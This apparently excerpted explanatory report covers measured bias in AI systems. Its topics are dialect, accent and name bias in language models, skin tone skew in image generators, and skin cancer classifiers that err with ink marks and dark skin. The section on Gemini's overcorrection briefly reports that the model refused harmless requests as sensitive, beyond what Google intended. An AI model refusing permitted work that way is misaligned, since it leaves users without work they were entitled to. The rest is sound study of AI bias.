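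A tweet about bad dreams is not evidence of a crime, so these trials have no correct verdict. The evidence of bias is the difference between the verdicts for the two versions of the tweet. That difference might be much smaller with a real case file or job application, which gives a model other information to use. Hofmann and colleagues warn that dialect may already affect systems that screen applicants' social media posts, but they did not test such a system.

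### Praise for the group, insults for the speaker

When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the top adjectives were all positive, including "brilliant", but the top adjectives for speakers of African American English were all negative. The researchers call stereotypes that appear in response to direct questions overt, and those that appear in response to dialect alone covert.

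The researchers suspected that human feedback had improved only the overt answers. In this common form of post-training, people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give more of the kind they prefer. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 this way but not its predecessor, GPT-3, so the researchers compared the adjectives that each model associated most strongly, using crowd-sourced ratings of how favourable each adjective is, from −2 to 2.

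| Average favourability of the adjectives | GPT-3, no human feedback | GPT-3.5, human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| For African Americans, named directly | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| For speakers of African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The improvement in the overt adjectives was statistically significant, unlike the small change in the covert ones. The gap between the two grew from 1.37 to 2.08, almost entirely because the answers to direct questions improved. A developer who tested only with direct questions would have seen a large reduction in bias.

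The comparison is only suggestive, because GPT-3.5 was a new model and may differ from GPT-3 in more than human feedback. A stronger test would train one model with and without human feedback and keep everything else the same.

### Race or low prestige

Hofmann and colleagues found that a general bias against non-standard English could not adequately explain the results. They tested this with Appalachian English and with text containing other deviations from the standard. Individual features of African American English, such as leaving out "is" or using "finna" for something about to happen, also evoked the stereotypes. Texts with more of these features evoked stronger stereotypes.

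Models can also be biased against dialects that are not associated with race. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that every model tested associated German dialects with negative adjectives, and that this bias also affected the models' decisions. The study tested ten models on text in seven regional varieties and on the same content in standard German, according to AIhub's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (2025). A press release from Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz (2025) lists GPT-5 and Llama among the affected models.

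In the German study, describing people as dialect speakers produced more bias than showing the model their dialect, the reverse of the American result. Developers may have trained models to be careful about race but not about regional groups such as Bavarians, though the German result alone cannot confirm this.

Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University in Canada designed a study to separate the effect of a speaker's race from that of a dialect's prestige. African American English and standard American English differ in both, so comparing only those two dialects cannot fully separate the effects. Abdullah and Orji added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. If a model rates only the Pidgin speaker poorly, prestige is the more likely reason, but if it rates both Nigerian speakers poorly, the more likely reason is their perceived race or nationality.

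Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes 260 groups of sentences, each with the same meaning in all four varieties. Ten open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, assessed the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. The researchers measured how much the models relied on words such as "reliable" and "shady", and collected more than half a million scores. They found that models can associate different dialects with different stereotypes. Orji argues that any difference must come from the dialect because the meaning is the same. That is mostly right, but translation can make a message sound more formal or polite, and a model may respond to that.

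### Accents in spoken requests

Some newer models accept speech directly, so they receive a speaker's accent as well as the words. *VIBE* (2026) tested such models on recordings of people with different first languages. On a second set of recordings from 24 speakers, the average score on its index of accent bias was 8.25 when the models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed job candidates. The models ranked similarly on both sets (a correlation of 0.76), so the pattern probably does not depend on a few unusual voices.

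*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared the quality of speech models' replies to speakers with different accents. Another language model graded the replies, and 18 people helped check its grading. LFM2-Audio's replies scored 0.59 points lower on helpfulness for Eastern European accents than for Southern British ones. For Qwen3-Omni, the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring accents was only 0.14 points.

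The result also depended on how the grader compared the replies. When it chose the better of two, replies to Eastern European speakers won 31.6% of the time and lost overall to those for every other accent. But when it picked the best and worst from a larger group, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English. The replies were about equally polite (88% of the paired comparisons for respectfulness were ties), so any disadvantage was in the quality of the help.

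These differences are evidence of bias by national origin. They say little about race, since most people in Eastern Europe are white.

### Names and word lists

Names are a simpler signal of race, and researchers have long used them to test employers for bias. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. GPT-4 had done well on standard bias tests. For example, it correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time when a question lacked the information needed to answer it.

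In one test, Bai and colleagues gave a model a list of words and told it to write one of two group labels after each. For race, the score is:

bias = (share of the words labelled "black" that are negative) + (share of the words labelled "white" that are positive) − 1

If both labels get an equal mix of negative and positive words, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. In one answer, GPT-4 labelled all eight negative words "black" and all eight positive words "white", which gives the maximum score of 1.

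The bias was smaller for African and Arab names than for the word "black", and absent for Asian and Hispanic names. Part of the bias may therefore come from the word itself, which English also uses in phrases unrelated to people, such as "black mood".

In a second test, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then recommended one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial one. It was more likely to recommend the white candidate for the executive post. Candidates with Hispanic, Asian and Arabic names also tended to get the lower-status job. Across all eight models, biases appeared for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, and those about race were the strongest. However, the models favoured gay candidates, so not every bias went against the disadvantaged group.

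GPT-4's scores on the word test helped predict its decisions, with the odds of a discriminatory decision rising by a factor of about 2.7 for each one-point increase. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt for this analysis, so its word list may have influenced the decision that followed.

Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, adapted a psychological test in which people usually take longer to sort words when the rule contradicts a common stereotype. They told five models to sort names under a rule that either matched or contradicted a stereotype, and counted the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the models' reasoning before they answered. Across ten tests, including three on race, o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average when the rule contradicted the stereotype.

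On two of the three lists of European American and African American names, four of the models used more tokens when the rule contradicted the stereotype. On the third list, only o3-mini and Qwen-3 8B did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead used about 47 to 58 more tokens when the rule matched the stereotype, on all three lists. It often identified the task as a bias test.

About 85% of o3-mini's refusals came when the rule contradicted a stereotype, whereas about 84% of Claude's came when the rule matched one. Lee and Lai attribute this contrast to differences in post-training, but did not test this by varying the training. The experiment is better evidence of learned associations than of biased decisions, because longer reasoning is not unfair treatment.

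### How a model learns to judge a speaker

A model can learn these associations just by predicting text. Suppose that, in the training data, the word "lazy" follows 3 in every 1,000 passages of African American English and 1 in every 1,000 passages of standard English. A model that predicts the next word accurately will make "lazy" three times as likely after African American English. When someone asks the model what kind of person wrote a tweet, that prediction becomes a judgement of the writer. The training text doesn't have to mention race. Hofmann and colleagues point out that the web contains mock versions of the dialect, written to ridicule its speakers.

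The researchers did not change the pretraining text and retrain a model, so pretraining is an inferred cause. Other research supports this inference, including the link Yahia and colleagues found between stereotypes and frequent word pairings.

Human feedback can leave such an association in place because it mainly changes the kinds of answers that people compare. Developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjust the language model to get higher scores from it. An insulting answer to a question about what Black people are like will get a low score. But if the comparisons never include judgements about the author of a tweet, nothing in this stage directly discourages harsher judgements of people who use one dialect. Hofmann and colleagues say that common human feedback datasets lack examples that would teach a model to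 treat speakers of both dialects equally. Adding such examples and repeating the training would test this explanation.

The reward model can also introduce bias. *Rejected Dialects* compared reward models' scores for matching texts in African American English and white mainstream English. The models were on average 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences for the African American English texts, and often gave those texts lower scores. They also favoured replies in mainstream English when the user had written in African American English. The tests did not measure how much of this bias reaches a finished chatbot.

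Making models better at understanding a dialect may not make their judgements fairer. Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models handled African American English better but showed stronger covert stereotypes about its speakers. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) found that performance gaps build up at several stages, from splitting text into tokens to answering the user.

### The dispute over forced comparisons

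Much of the evidence on names comes from tests that make a model choose between two people. When Bai and colleagues instead gave GPT-4 a single profile and a yes-or-no question about giving that person a role, its decisions were less biased. Across all their categories, the ratio of yes to no answers for favourable roles was similar for people from marginalised groups (0.97) and others (0.93). For unfavourable roles, it was higher for people from marginalised groups (0.85) than for others (0.59).

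*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate the writers of matched pairs of tweets on 12 traits, either separately or together. The models were more biased against African American English when they saw both tweets together.

Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, examined the problem more systematically by converting existing bias tests into both forms. In a simplified example, researchers could ask a model whether a school should hire Mary as a maths teacher and, separately, whether it should hire James, or they could ask it to choose between them. The study measured the gap between the model's preferences for the two groups. With invented numbers, if the model's answer is yes 82% of the time for James and 80% for Mary, the gap is 0.02. If the same model picks James in 75% of direct choices and Mary in 25%,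 the gap is 0.50.

The main analysis covered ten open-weight models. On three of the five main gender tests, the gap barely exceeded 0.1 when the models assessed each option alone. On one of those three, it rose to between 0.51 and 0.82 when they had to choose between the options. The results for race and religion were broadly similar. Larger models usually had larger gaps in forced choices about race, though the relationship was not statistically significant on two of the five tests.

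Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that forcing a model to choose reveals preferences that separate questions miss. They recommend forced choices as a stress test, but advise people who use models for real decisions to assess candidates separately where possible. They also dispute the idea that only indirect tests can find bias in modern models, because direct questions revealed plenty of bias when the models had to choose.

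The larger gap is probably not a good estimate of everyday discrimination. If two candidates are equally qualified, the model has nothing else to base its choice on, so a slight preference can decide almost every case, as the cutoff did for the lender with two districts. When Marcuzzi and colleagues supplied enough information to settle the question, the difference between the two methods was no longer statistically significant.

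Many models also decline to choose when given the option. On one gender test, eight of the ten models chose "prefer not to answer" in more than 90% of comparisons. Marcuzzi and colleagues stress that the remaining answers were still skewed, but a skew in so few answers would affect few people. On another gender test, no model declined more than 20% of the time, so a neutral option is not a reliable safeguard.

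When forced to choose, the models sometimes favoured the traditionally disadvantaged group. They tended to choose women over men when only one person could receive a benefit, and they overwhelmingly attributed toxic statements to men.

Studies disagree on whether step-by-step reasoning reduces bias in language models. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that it increased bias in forced choices. On one gender test, the gap for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was 0.65 with reasoning and 0.00 without. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning reduced bias by up to 91% in some settings, but the effect varied with the model and the type of bias. The studies used different tasks, which may explain the disagreement.

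The objection to forced comparisons applies more to the work on names than to the original dialect study. Hofmann and colleagues presented each tweet separately, so the models never had to choose between a speaker of African American English and one of standard English. A landlord who asks a chatbot to pick one of two applicants does force a choice, so the paired tests are more relevant to that use.

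## Skin tone and colour cast in AI-generated pictures

When a user doesn't specify a skin tone, image generators mostly produce people with light skin, but some have produced darker skin for low-paid jobs and for criminals. Google tried to correct this kind of skew in its Gemini app, and in February 2024 users got pictures of Black Nazi soldiers. A year later, ChatGPT users noticed a yellow tint in its pictures, whatever the subject. Training data probably explains much of the skew in skin tone, but the cause of the tint is unknown.

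### What the prompt leaves out

Image generators learn from captioned pictures. Stable Diffusion, a free generator from Stability AI, learned from LAION-5B, a collection of more than 5 billion captioned pictures from the web. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture, and the network learns to remove the noise with the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by the user's request, or prompt.

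The prompt "a judge" doesn't specify skin tone, so a network that has learned its training data well will draw light-skinned judges about as often as they appeared in that data with similar captions. Other words in the prompt can also affect skin tone. *TrueSkin* (2025) found that the generator FLUX.1-dev tended to draw darker skin when a prompt mentioned braided hair, even if the only skin tone in the prompt was "pale".

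A setting called guidance can make the typical result even more common. At each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the program exaggerates the difference. Suppose half of all portraits in the data show light skin, but 80% of those captioned "judge" do (odds of 4 to 1). In an idealised calculation, which real generators follow only roughly, a guidance of 1 keeps those odds, a guidance of 2 squares them to 16 to 1 (94% light skin), and a guidance of 3 cubes them to 64 to 1 (98%).

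Guidance also changes colours. *Too Vivid to Be Real?* (2026) paired each of 189,490 real photographs with six pictures generated at increasing levels of guidance. Raising guidance above its default distorted the colours, from slight enhancement to strong over-saturation. A developer can therefore introduce a colour bias without changing the training data.

### Stable Diffusion in 2023

For Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023), reporters generated 300 pictures for each of 14 jobs and three crime-related words, 5,100 in all. They averaged the skin colour within each face and placed the result on the Fitzpatrick scale, counting types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker.

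Most of the pictures for each of the seven high-paying jobs showed people with lighter skin. Darker skin appeared in 70% of the pictures of fast-food workers and 68% of those of social workers, although 70% of American fast-food workers and 65% of social workers are white. It also appeared in over 80% of the pictures for "inmate", while people of colour make up less than half of the US federal prison population. The pictures of chief executives and lawyers were closer to the labour statistics, as more than 80% showed lighter skin and more than 80% of people in those jobs are white.

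These comparisons are rough. As Bloomberg acknowledged, the pictures were sorted by skin tone and the statistics by race. American labour statistics also record Hispanic origin separately from race, so many workers counted as white may have skin of type IV or darker. And the average colour of a face depends partly on the lighting. But these problems are unlikely to account for a gap as large as the one for fast-food workers.

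Srinivasan (2024) reports that Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 all under-represented women and African Americans in pictures of occupations, more so than labour statistics or Google's image results did. The design platform Canva told Bloomberg that its users had made 114 million pictures with Stable Diffusion.

### Audits of newer models

In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested two commercial models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. He gave each model four prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic" and "someone, photorealistic", and collected 400 pictures per prompt. A face analysis program then estimated the race of each person shown.

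| Estimated race | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1,535 (95.9%) | 1,550 (96.9%) |
| Latino or Hispanic | 42 (2.6%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Middle Eastern | 23 (1.4%) | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 38 (2.4%) |
| Asian | 0 | 6 (0.4%) |

Such programs make mistakes, so the small numbers are unreliable, but errors could not plausibly explain why the 96% figure is so far from the makeup of the world's population.

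Balestri also measured skin tone. His software first corrected each picture for tinted light by treating the brightest background pixels as white and adjusting the whole picture to match, so that warm light would not be measured as darker skin. GPT's faces averaged about 3.5 on the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest), and Gemini's averaged between 4.2 and 5.1, depending on the prompt. GPT's faces were therefore lighter on average, although it drew more Black people than Gemini. Make-up may explain part of the difference, because Gemini drew women in 94% of its pictures, often with blush on their cheeks, which the software measured as skin.

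Prompts that name a job give more variety. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) examined four generations of Stable Diffusion and found a white share of 56% for occupations dominated by men and 62% for those dominated by women. Black people made up 9.7% overall. Social workers had the lowest white share, at 47%, which fits Bloomberg's finding. The white share rose slightly from the oldest model to the newest. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) tested several generators on 12 occupations, and light skin dominated in most of them.

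A newer image generator can draw whiter workforces than its predecessor and still draw darker skin for people with stigmatised identities. *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan, 2026) tested three versions of Stable Diffusion with prompts for people with 93 such identities, such as "a person who has psoriasis". XL, the newest of the three, drew skin that was 13.5% darker than in the earlier versions.

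Skew is hard to measure with a neutral prompt such as "a person" because there is no agreed correct answer. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) instead uses prompts for which real figures exist, based on occupations, surnames and places in which a particular racial group is most common. It then compares the group's share of the generated pictures with its actual share.

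Changes in skin tone are easier to measure in photo editing, because the edited portrait can be compared with the original. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) tested three editing models and found lighter skin in 62% to 71% of the edited portraits. The rate was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for white people. Part of the effect may be general brightening, since white people's skin was often lightened too. But that would not explain the racial gap, or why the models changed the apparent race of 14% of the Indian people and only 1% of the white people.

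### Copying a skew or exaggerating it

If pictures on the web already over-represent dark-skinned fast-food workers, an image generator that exactly reproduces the proportions in its training data will over-represent them too. To find out whether the model adds to the bias, researchers have to compare its output with the training pictures. They can do this for Stable Diffusion because its training pictures came from LAION-5B, which is public. The available comparisons are about gender, but the same reasoning applies to race.

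*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) compared the gender ratios of generated pictures with those of training pictures whose captions named an occupation. Stable Diffusion appeared to exaggerate the skew in its training data by 12.57% on average, but the captions were more detailed than the prompts and often mentioned the person's gender. Most of the exaggeration disappeared when the comparison used more closely matched captions and prompts.

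Suppose, for example, that 1,000 captions mention a judge, and 200 of their pictures show a judge with dark skin. The caption gives the judge's race in 150 of those 200, while no caption mentions that a judge is white. The prompt "a judge" most resembles the 850 captions that leave race out, and only 50 of their pictures, about 6%, show a judge with dark skin. A model that matches those pictures will draw dark-skinned judges about 6% of the time. It will seem to have exaggerated the skew, because the share in the full data is 20%.

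Stable Diffusion relies on CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text. Balestri cites some evidence, from Wolfe and Caliskan, that CLIP tends to label white and male faces as "person" but to mention race or gender for others. This could help explain why the prompt "a person" so often produces a white face.

*Fair Diffusion* (2023) also compared the gender skew in Stable Diffusion's pictures with that in LAION-5B, and found no consistent difference. The skew was stronger in the generated pictures than in the data for firefighters, about the same for coaches and weaker for designers.

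Stability AI told Bloomberg that all AI models have biases "representative of the datasets they are trained on". It planned to train models on data from particular countries, which would have been a good test of this claim, but had not started. None of the studies above retrained a generator on pictures with a different racial mix, so training data is a well-supported but inferred cause of the skew in skin tone.

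### Gemini's overcorrection

In early February 2024, Google's Gemini app began generating pictures of people, using a model called Imagen 2. Within three weeks, users were sharing its pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and complaining that Gemini seemed to refuse requests for white people, as Gizmodo (2024) reported. According to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, Google stopped the app from generating pictures of people on 22 February.

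The next day Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for football players probably don't want them all to be of one ethnicity. This tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and refused harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive. Raghavan said that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse pictures of any group.

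The training pictures must have shown very few Black Nazi soldiers, so a generator that simply copied them would have accurately drawn nearly all the soldiers white. Yann LeCun's explanation for the whitened picture of Obama, that the training data was biased, therefore doesn't work here.

The correction seems to have treated every prompt as if it left race open. If a developer makes a generator draw four racial groups equally often, the result is reasonable for "a doctor" but wrong for "a German soldier in 1943", where the date and country already narrow down who the person was likely to be. A better rule would add variety only when the prompt leaves race open, but the system would then need a way to identify those prompts.

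Google's account is strong evidence, because the company knew how it had tuned the feature and had little reason to invent an embarrassing mistake. But Raghavan did not describe the tuning in detail or publish results with and without it, so by the standards used for the other cases, the cause is inferred.

Google promised to improve the feature and test it extensively before turning it back on. Its image models draw people again, and in January 2026 the one Balestri tested drew white people 96% of the time by default. That is close to the lack of variety Google had set out to avoid. Balestri sent his prompts directly to the model through Google's service for developers, so the Gemini app may give different results if it adds its own instructions.

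Other attempts at correction have also had mixed results. Stanford HAI's *Demographic Stereotypes* (2023) found substantial bias in DALL-E despite OpenAI's safeguards. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) tested whether changing the prompt could diversify pictures of five occupations. The changes worked well for Google's Imagen 4 and Stable Diffusion XL Turbo but had little effect on DALL-E 3. Grok-2 Image often overcorrected, replacing one uniform set of people with another. Having a language model write varied prompts can also fail, because language models can miss the racial quotas they are given.

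### ChatGPT's yellow tint

OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, as part of its model GPT-4o. Neurohive's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* reports that 130 million people made more than 700 million pictures with it in the first week. By 28 March a Reddit user had posted a comic about AI art "always having a yellow tint", according to Know Your Meme's *AI Art Becoming Yellow*.

Yan, Ye and colleagues (2025) reported in *GPT-ImgEval* that GPT-4o's pictures tended to have yellow, orange and warm lighting unless the prompt specified something else. They judged this by eye and did not measure the colours.

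In *Fixing OpenAI's color bias with simple RGB scaling*, the image company Freepik measured the yellow cast in GPT-4o's pictures. It gave the model reference pictures, asked for exact copies, and compared the average red, green and blue values. Every copy had the cast. All three values fell slightly, but blue fell the most, which makes a picture look yellow. This is also a bias in the statistical sense, because the reference picture's values are the true ones. Freepik sells a tool that corrects the tint, so it had an interest in finding it, but its result agrees with what users and researchers saw.

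Freepik found that multiplying each colour by a fixed factor worked better than adding a fixed amount. In a hypothetical example, a light grey's blue value falls from 200 to 180 and a dark grey's falls from 20 to 18. Adding 20 to both corrects the light grey but raises the dark grey to 38, making it visibly blue. Multiplying both by 1.11 corrects the two greys.

Small colour shifts add up when people edit a picture repeatedly. If each copy loses 3% of the remaining blue, the 20th copy has lost 46%. In *Gpt-image-1 Transparency / "Remove background" also cuts out other white spots*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that a picture became "more yellowed and faded with every pass". Daily Dot described a video, viewed 9.1 million times, in which someone repeatedly told ChatGPT to copy a photograph of a white woman exactly. Her skin darkened and her hair changed until the picture showed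 a Black woman. The tint may have started this by making her face slightly darker in each copy, after which the model drew features that are more common with darker skin. Nobody appears to have tested that, and one video could be an unusual case. The portrait editors described above usually made skin lighter.

Several explanations for the tint are in circulation:

- The training data may contain many warm pictures, such as photographs taken near sunset, old paintings and faded or sepia prints. Yan and colleagues think that an uneven mix of colours in the data, or a style learned from it, is the likely cause.
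- Post-training may have favoured warm light, if the people who compared pictures liked it.
- GPT-4o may shift the colours when it converts a picture into its internal form and back. Yan and colleagues found that it could not return a picture unchanged even when told to, and often altered the lighting and colour.

The most popular explanation for the tint is warm training data. However, other companies also train on pictures from the web, and TechRadar's *Tired of that yellow tint in ChatGPT images?* describes the tint as specific to ChatGPT. Some of Google's models seem to have a different one. In *Edited images return with a slight pink color cast*, a developer reports that edited pictures started to come back slightly pink after Google replaced a preview model with a newer version. This suggests that the cause is particular to each model, though it could still be the model's training data.

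Freepik's test makes it unlikely that the tint comes only from GPT-4o's choice of sunny scenes or old-fashioned styles, because the reference pictures already determined the scene and style. The test does not distinguish between the three explanations, but OpenAI could narrow them down by converting photographs into the model's internal form and back without generating anything new. If the photographs came back yellow, the conversion would be the cause.

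OpenAI does not appear to have explained the tint publicly, so its cause is a matter of conjecture. Later versions may have reduced the tint. Neurohive says GPT Image 1.5, released in December 2025, reproduced colours more accurately. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) promises "more natural lighting" but does not mention a yellow tint or give any colour measurements.

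## Skin cancer classifiers, dark skin and purple ink

The accuracy of software that looks for skin cancer in photographs can vary with skin colour and with ink marks on the skin. A classifier approved for sale in Europe raised false alarms on more than three times as many harmless moles after researchers drew on the surrounding skin in purple ink. The researchers photographed the same moles with and without the ink, so its effect is easy to establish. In another study, two classifiers missed far more cancers on dark skin than on light skin. It is harder to tell how much of this difference was due to skin tone, partly because the cancers on dark skin were mostly of rarer kinds.

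### From photograph to diagnosis

The input to a skin cancer classifier is a close-up of a lesion, which is an abnormal spot or growth. It can be an ordinary photograph or a dermoscopic one, taken through a magnifying lens held to the skin. DeepDerm, a research model, shrinks each picture to 299 by 299 pixels, or about 268,000 colour values. These cover the lesion, the skin around it, and any hair, ruler or ink in the frame.

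The label is usually "benign" or "malignant". The most reliable labels come from biopsies, in which a pathologist examines a tissue sample under a microscope. Many developers instead use the opinions of dermatologists who have looked only at the photograph.

The finished model gives each lesion a score and flags those above a cutoff. Sensitivity is the share of cancers it flags. Specificity is the share of harmless lesions it does not flag, so a specificity of 84% means a false positive rate of 16%. Researchers also report the area under the curve (AUC), which Flores and colleagues used for COMPAS. Here, AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless lesion, so guessing gives 0.5.

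### The same moles with and without ink

Doctors often mark suspicious lesions with gentian violet, a purple dye, before removing them. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) tested how such marks affect a classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. The classifier's training data contained more than 120,000 dermoscopic images. The researchers photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without ink on the skin, and also cropped the pictures to remove the ink.

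| | No ink | Ink | Ink cropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas flagged (sensitivity) | 22 of 23 (95.7%) | 23 of 23 (100%) | 23 of 23 (100%) |
| Harmless moles left alone (specificity) | 90 of 107 (84.1%) | 49 of 107 (45.8%) | 104 of 107 (97.2%) |
| AUC | 0.969 | 0.922 | 0.993 |

The ink raised the number of false alarms from 17 to 58. The AUC fell only slightly, because the ink raised scores generally and most melanomas still scored higher than most moles. The ink did its damage mainly by pushing harmless moles over a fixed cutoff, and reporting only the AUC would have largely hidden this.

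Cropping reduced the false alarms to three, well below the 17 in the pictures without ink, so something else about the margins or the framing must also have caused false alarms. The experiment cannot show what it was, because cropping both removes the surrounding skin and makes the lesion fill more of the picture.

The comparison between inked and clean pictures is much more informative because it directly tested the ink's effect on the classifier. Each mole was pictured with and without ink, so the patient, skin tone and diagnosis were the same in both. Lighting or camera angle may have varied a little between shots, but that is unlikely to explain 41 extra false alarms. Heat maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a score, also pointed to the ink.

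### How ink becomes evidence of cancer

Suppose a training set contains pictures of 1,000 melanomas and 4,000 harmless moles, and doctors marked 30% of the melanomas but only 5% of the moles with purple ink. The set then has 300 marked melanomas and 200 marked moles. Melanomas make up 20% of all the pictures but 60% of the marked ones, so a model can reduce its training error by treating ink as a sign of cancer.

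Ink is six times as common on the melanomas as on the other lesions (30% against 5%), so it multiplies the odds of melanoma by six. If a mole's appearance alone suggests a 10% chance of melanoma, or odds of 1 to 9, ink raises the odds to 6 to 9, which is a 40% chance. This reasoning is sound in the training data, because the ink reflects a doctor's suspicion. It fails in a clinic where staff mark every lesion before photographing it, because the ink there is unrelated to the diagnosis. X-ray models can similarly pick up traces of hospital procedure.

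Winkler and colleagues suggest that their classifier learned the association because marks were more common in its melanoma training pictures. This is an inference, since they changed the test pictures but not the training data. A network trained on few pictures with ink might also mistake it for the dark or bluish pigment of a melanoma. The developer could test these explanations by removing the marked pictures, or adding ink to equal shares of moles and melanomas, and then retraining the model.

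The same shortcut could affect other tasks. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* (2021) describes a model that distinguishes deeper melanomas from those still confined to the surface layer. The researchers kept pictures with surgical marks, and acknowledged a theoretical risk that doctors had outlined the thicker, more suspicious melanomas more often. Winkler and colleagues advise against marking the skin before taking pictures for a classifier.

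### Three models on light and dark skin

Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues tested three models on a new image collection, Diverse Dermatology Images (*Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, Science Advances, 2022). The collection contains 656 ordinary photographs of biopsied lesions from Stanford's clinics between 2010 and 2020. Of these, 208 show light skin (Fitzpatrick types I and II, with 49 cancers) and 207 show dark skin (types V and VI, with 48 cancers). The rest show skin tones in between.

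ModelDerm was available through an online service. The researchers built DeepDerm, modelled on a well-known 2017 system, and HAM 10000, named after its training set. For each model, they kept the cutoff chosen on its original data, as a commercial developer would.

| | AUC in original tests | AUC, light skin | AUC, dark skin | Cancers flagged, light skin | Cancers flagged, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
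| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 41% | 12% |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 69% | 23% |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 2% | 6% |

All three did much worse than in their original tests, even on light skin. The Stanford lesions were difficult because a doctor had found each one doubtful enough to biopsy. HAM 10000 had also been trained only on dermoscopic images, and its cutoff worked so badly on the Stanford images that it classified almost everything as benign. Such drops are common. According to *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 review, the best algorithm in a 2019 international competition fell from 82.0% to 58.8% in balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged across diagnoses) on pictures closer to clinical practice.

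ModelDerm and DeepDerm flagged significantly fewer of the cancers on dark skin than on light skin, but they also flagged fewer of the harmless lesions. DeepDerm's false positive rate was 62% on light skin and 32% on dark skin. A lower cutoff for dark skin would have caught more cancers but also caused more false alarms. It would not have made DeepDerm useful on dark skin, where its AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing.

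### Rarer cancers and different photographs

Skin cancers on dark skin are often of different types from those on light skin, and photographs of them may come from different clinics or cameras. These differences could make a model do worse on dark skin even if skin tone itself had no effect.

Daneshjou and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching each lesion on dark skin with one on light skin. The two lesions had to have the same biopsy diagnosis, made within the same three-year period, and come from patients of the same sex whose ages were within ten years of each other. When they found no exact match, they accepted a similar lesion that kept the ratio of cancers to harmless lesions the same.

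The matching controlled well for the source of the pictures, since both groups came from the same clinics, where staff photographed lesions from about six inches away. *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), an earlier version of the study, reported no significant difference in photo quality between light and dark skin. It also noted that DeepDerm's training data included images from the same sites. Ink cannot explain the gap either, because although DeepDerm did worse on pictures with rulers or marks, fewer of the pictures of dark skin had them. Quality ratings may still miss subtler problems, such as the underexposure that also affects face recognition.

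The two groups were less well matched by disease. Common types made up 42 of the 49 cancers on light skin but only 16 of the 48 on dark skin. The rest were rarer diseases, such as cancers of the immune system that appear in the skin. The models had trained mostly on common diseases, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only those, both benign and malignant.

| Common diseases only | AUC, light skin | AUC, dark skin | Cancers flagged, light skin | Cancers flagged, dark skin |
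|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.68 | 0.70 | 19 of 42 | 4 of 16 |
| DeepDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 | 30 of 42 | 5 of 16 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 1 of 42 | 1 of 16 |

ModelDerm's gap in AUC disappeared, so rarer diseases may account for much of it. The gaps for DeepDerm and HAM 10000 remained. This is consistent with their training data, since ModelDerm was trained on white and Asian patients and the other two mostly on white patients. But 16 cancers is a very small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for ModelDerm's AUC on dark skin runs from 0.57 to 0.82, so the true gap could be considerable in either direction.

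### Further training on diverse photographs

Daneshjou and colleagues then continued training DeepDerm and HAM 10000 on 60% of the Stanford pictures, a step called fine-tuning. They used another 20% to choose the best version and tested it on the remaining 20%, repeating the process with 20 random splits. They could not fine-tune ModelDerm because they had no access to its weights.

| | Light skin, before | Light skin, after | Dark skin, before | Dark skin, after |
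|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm (AUC) | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| HAM 10000 (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

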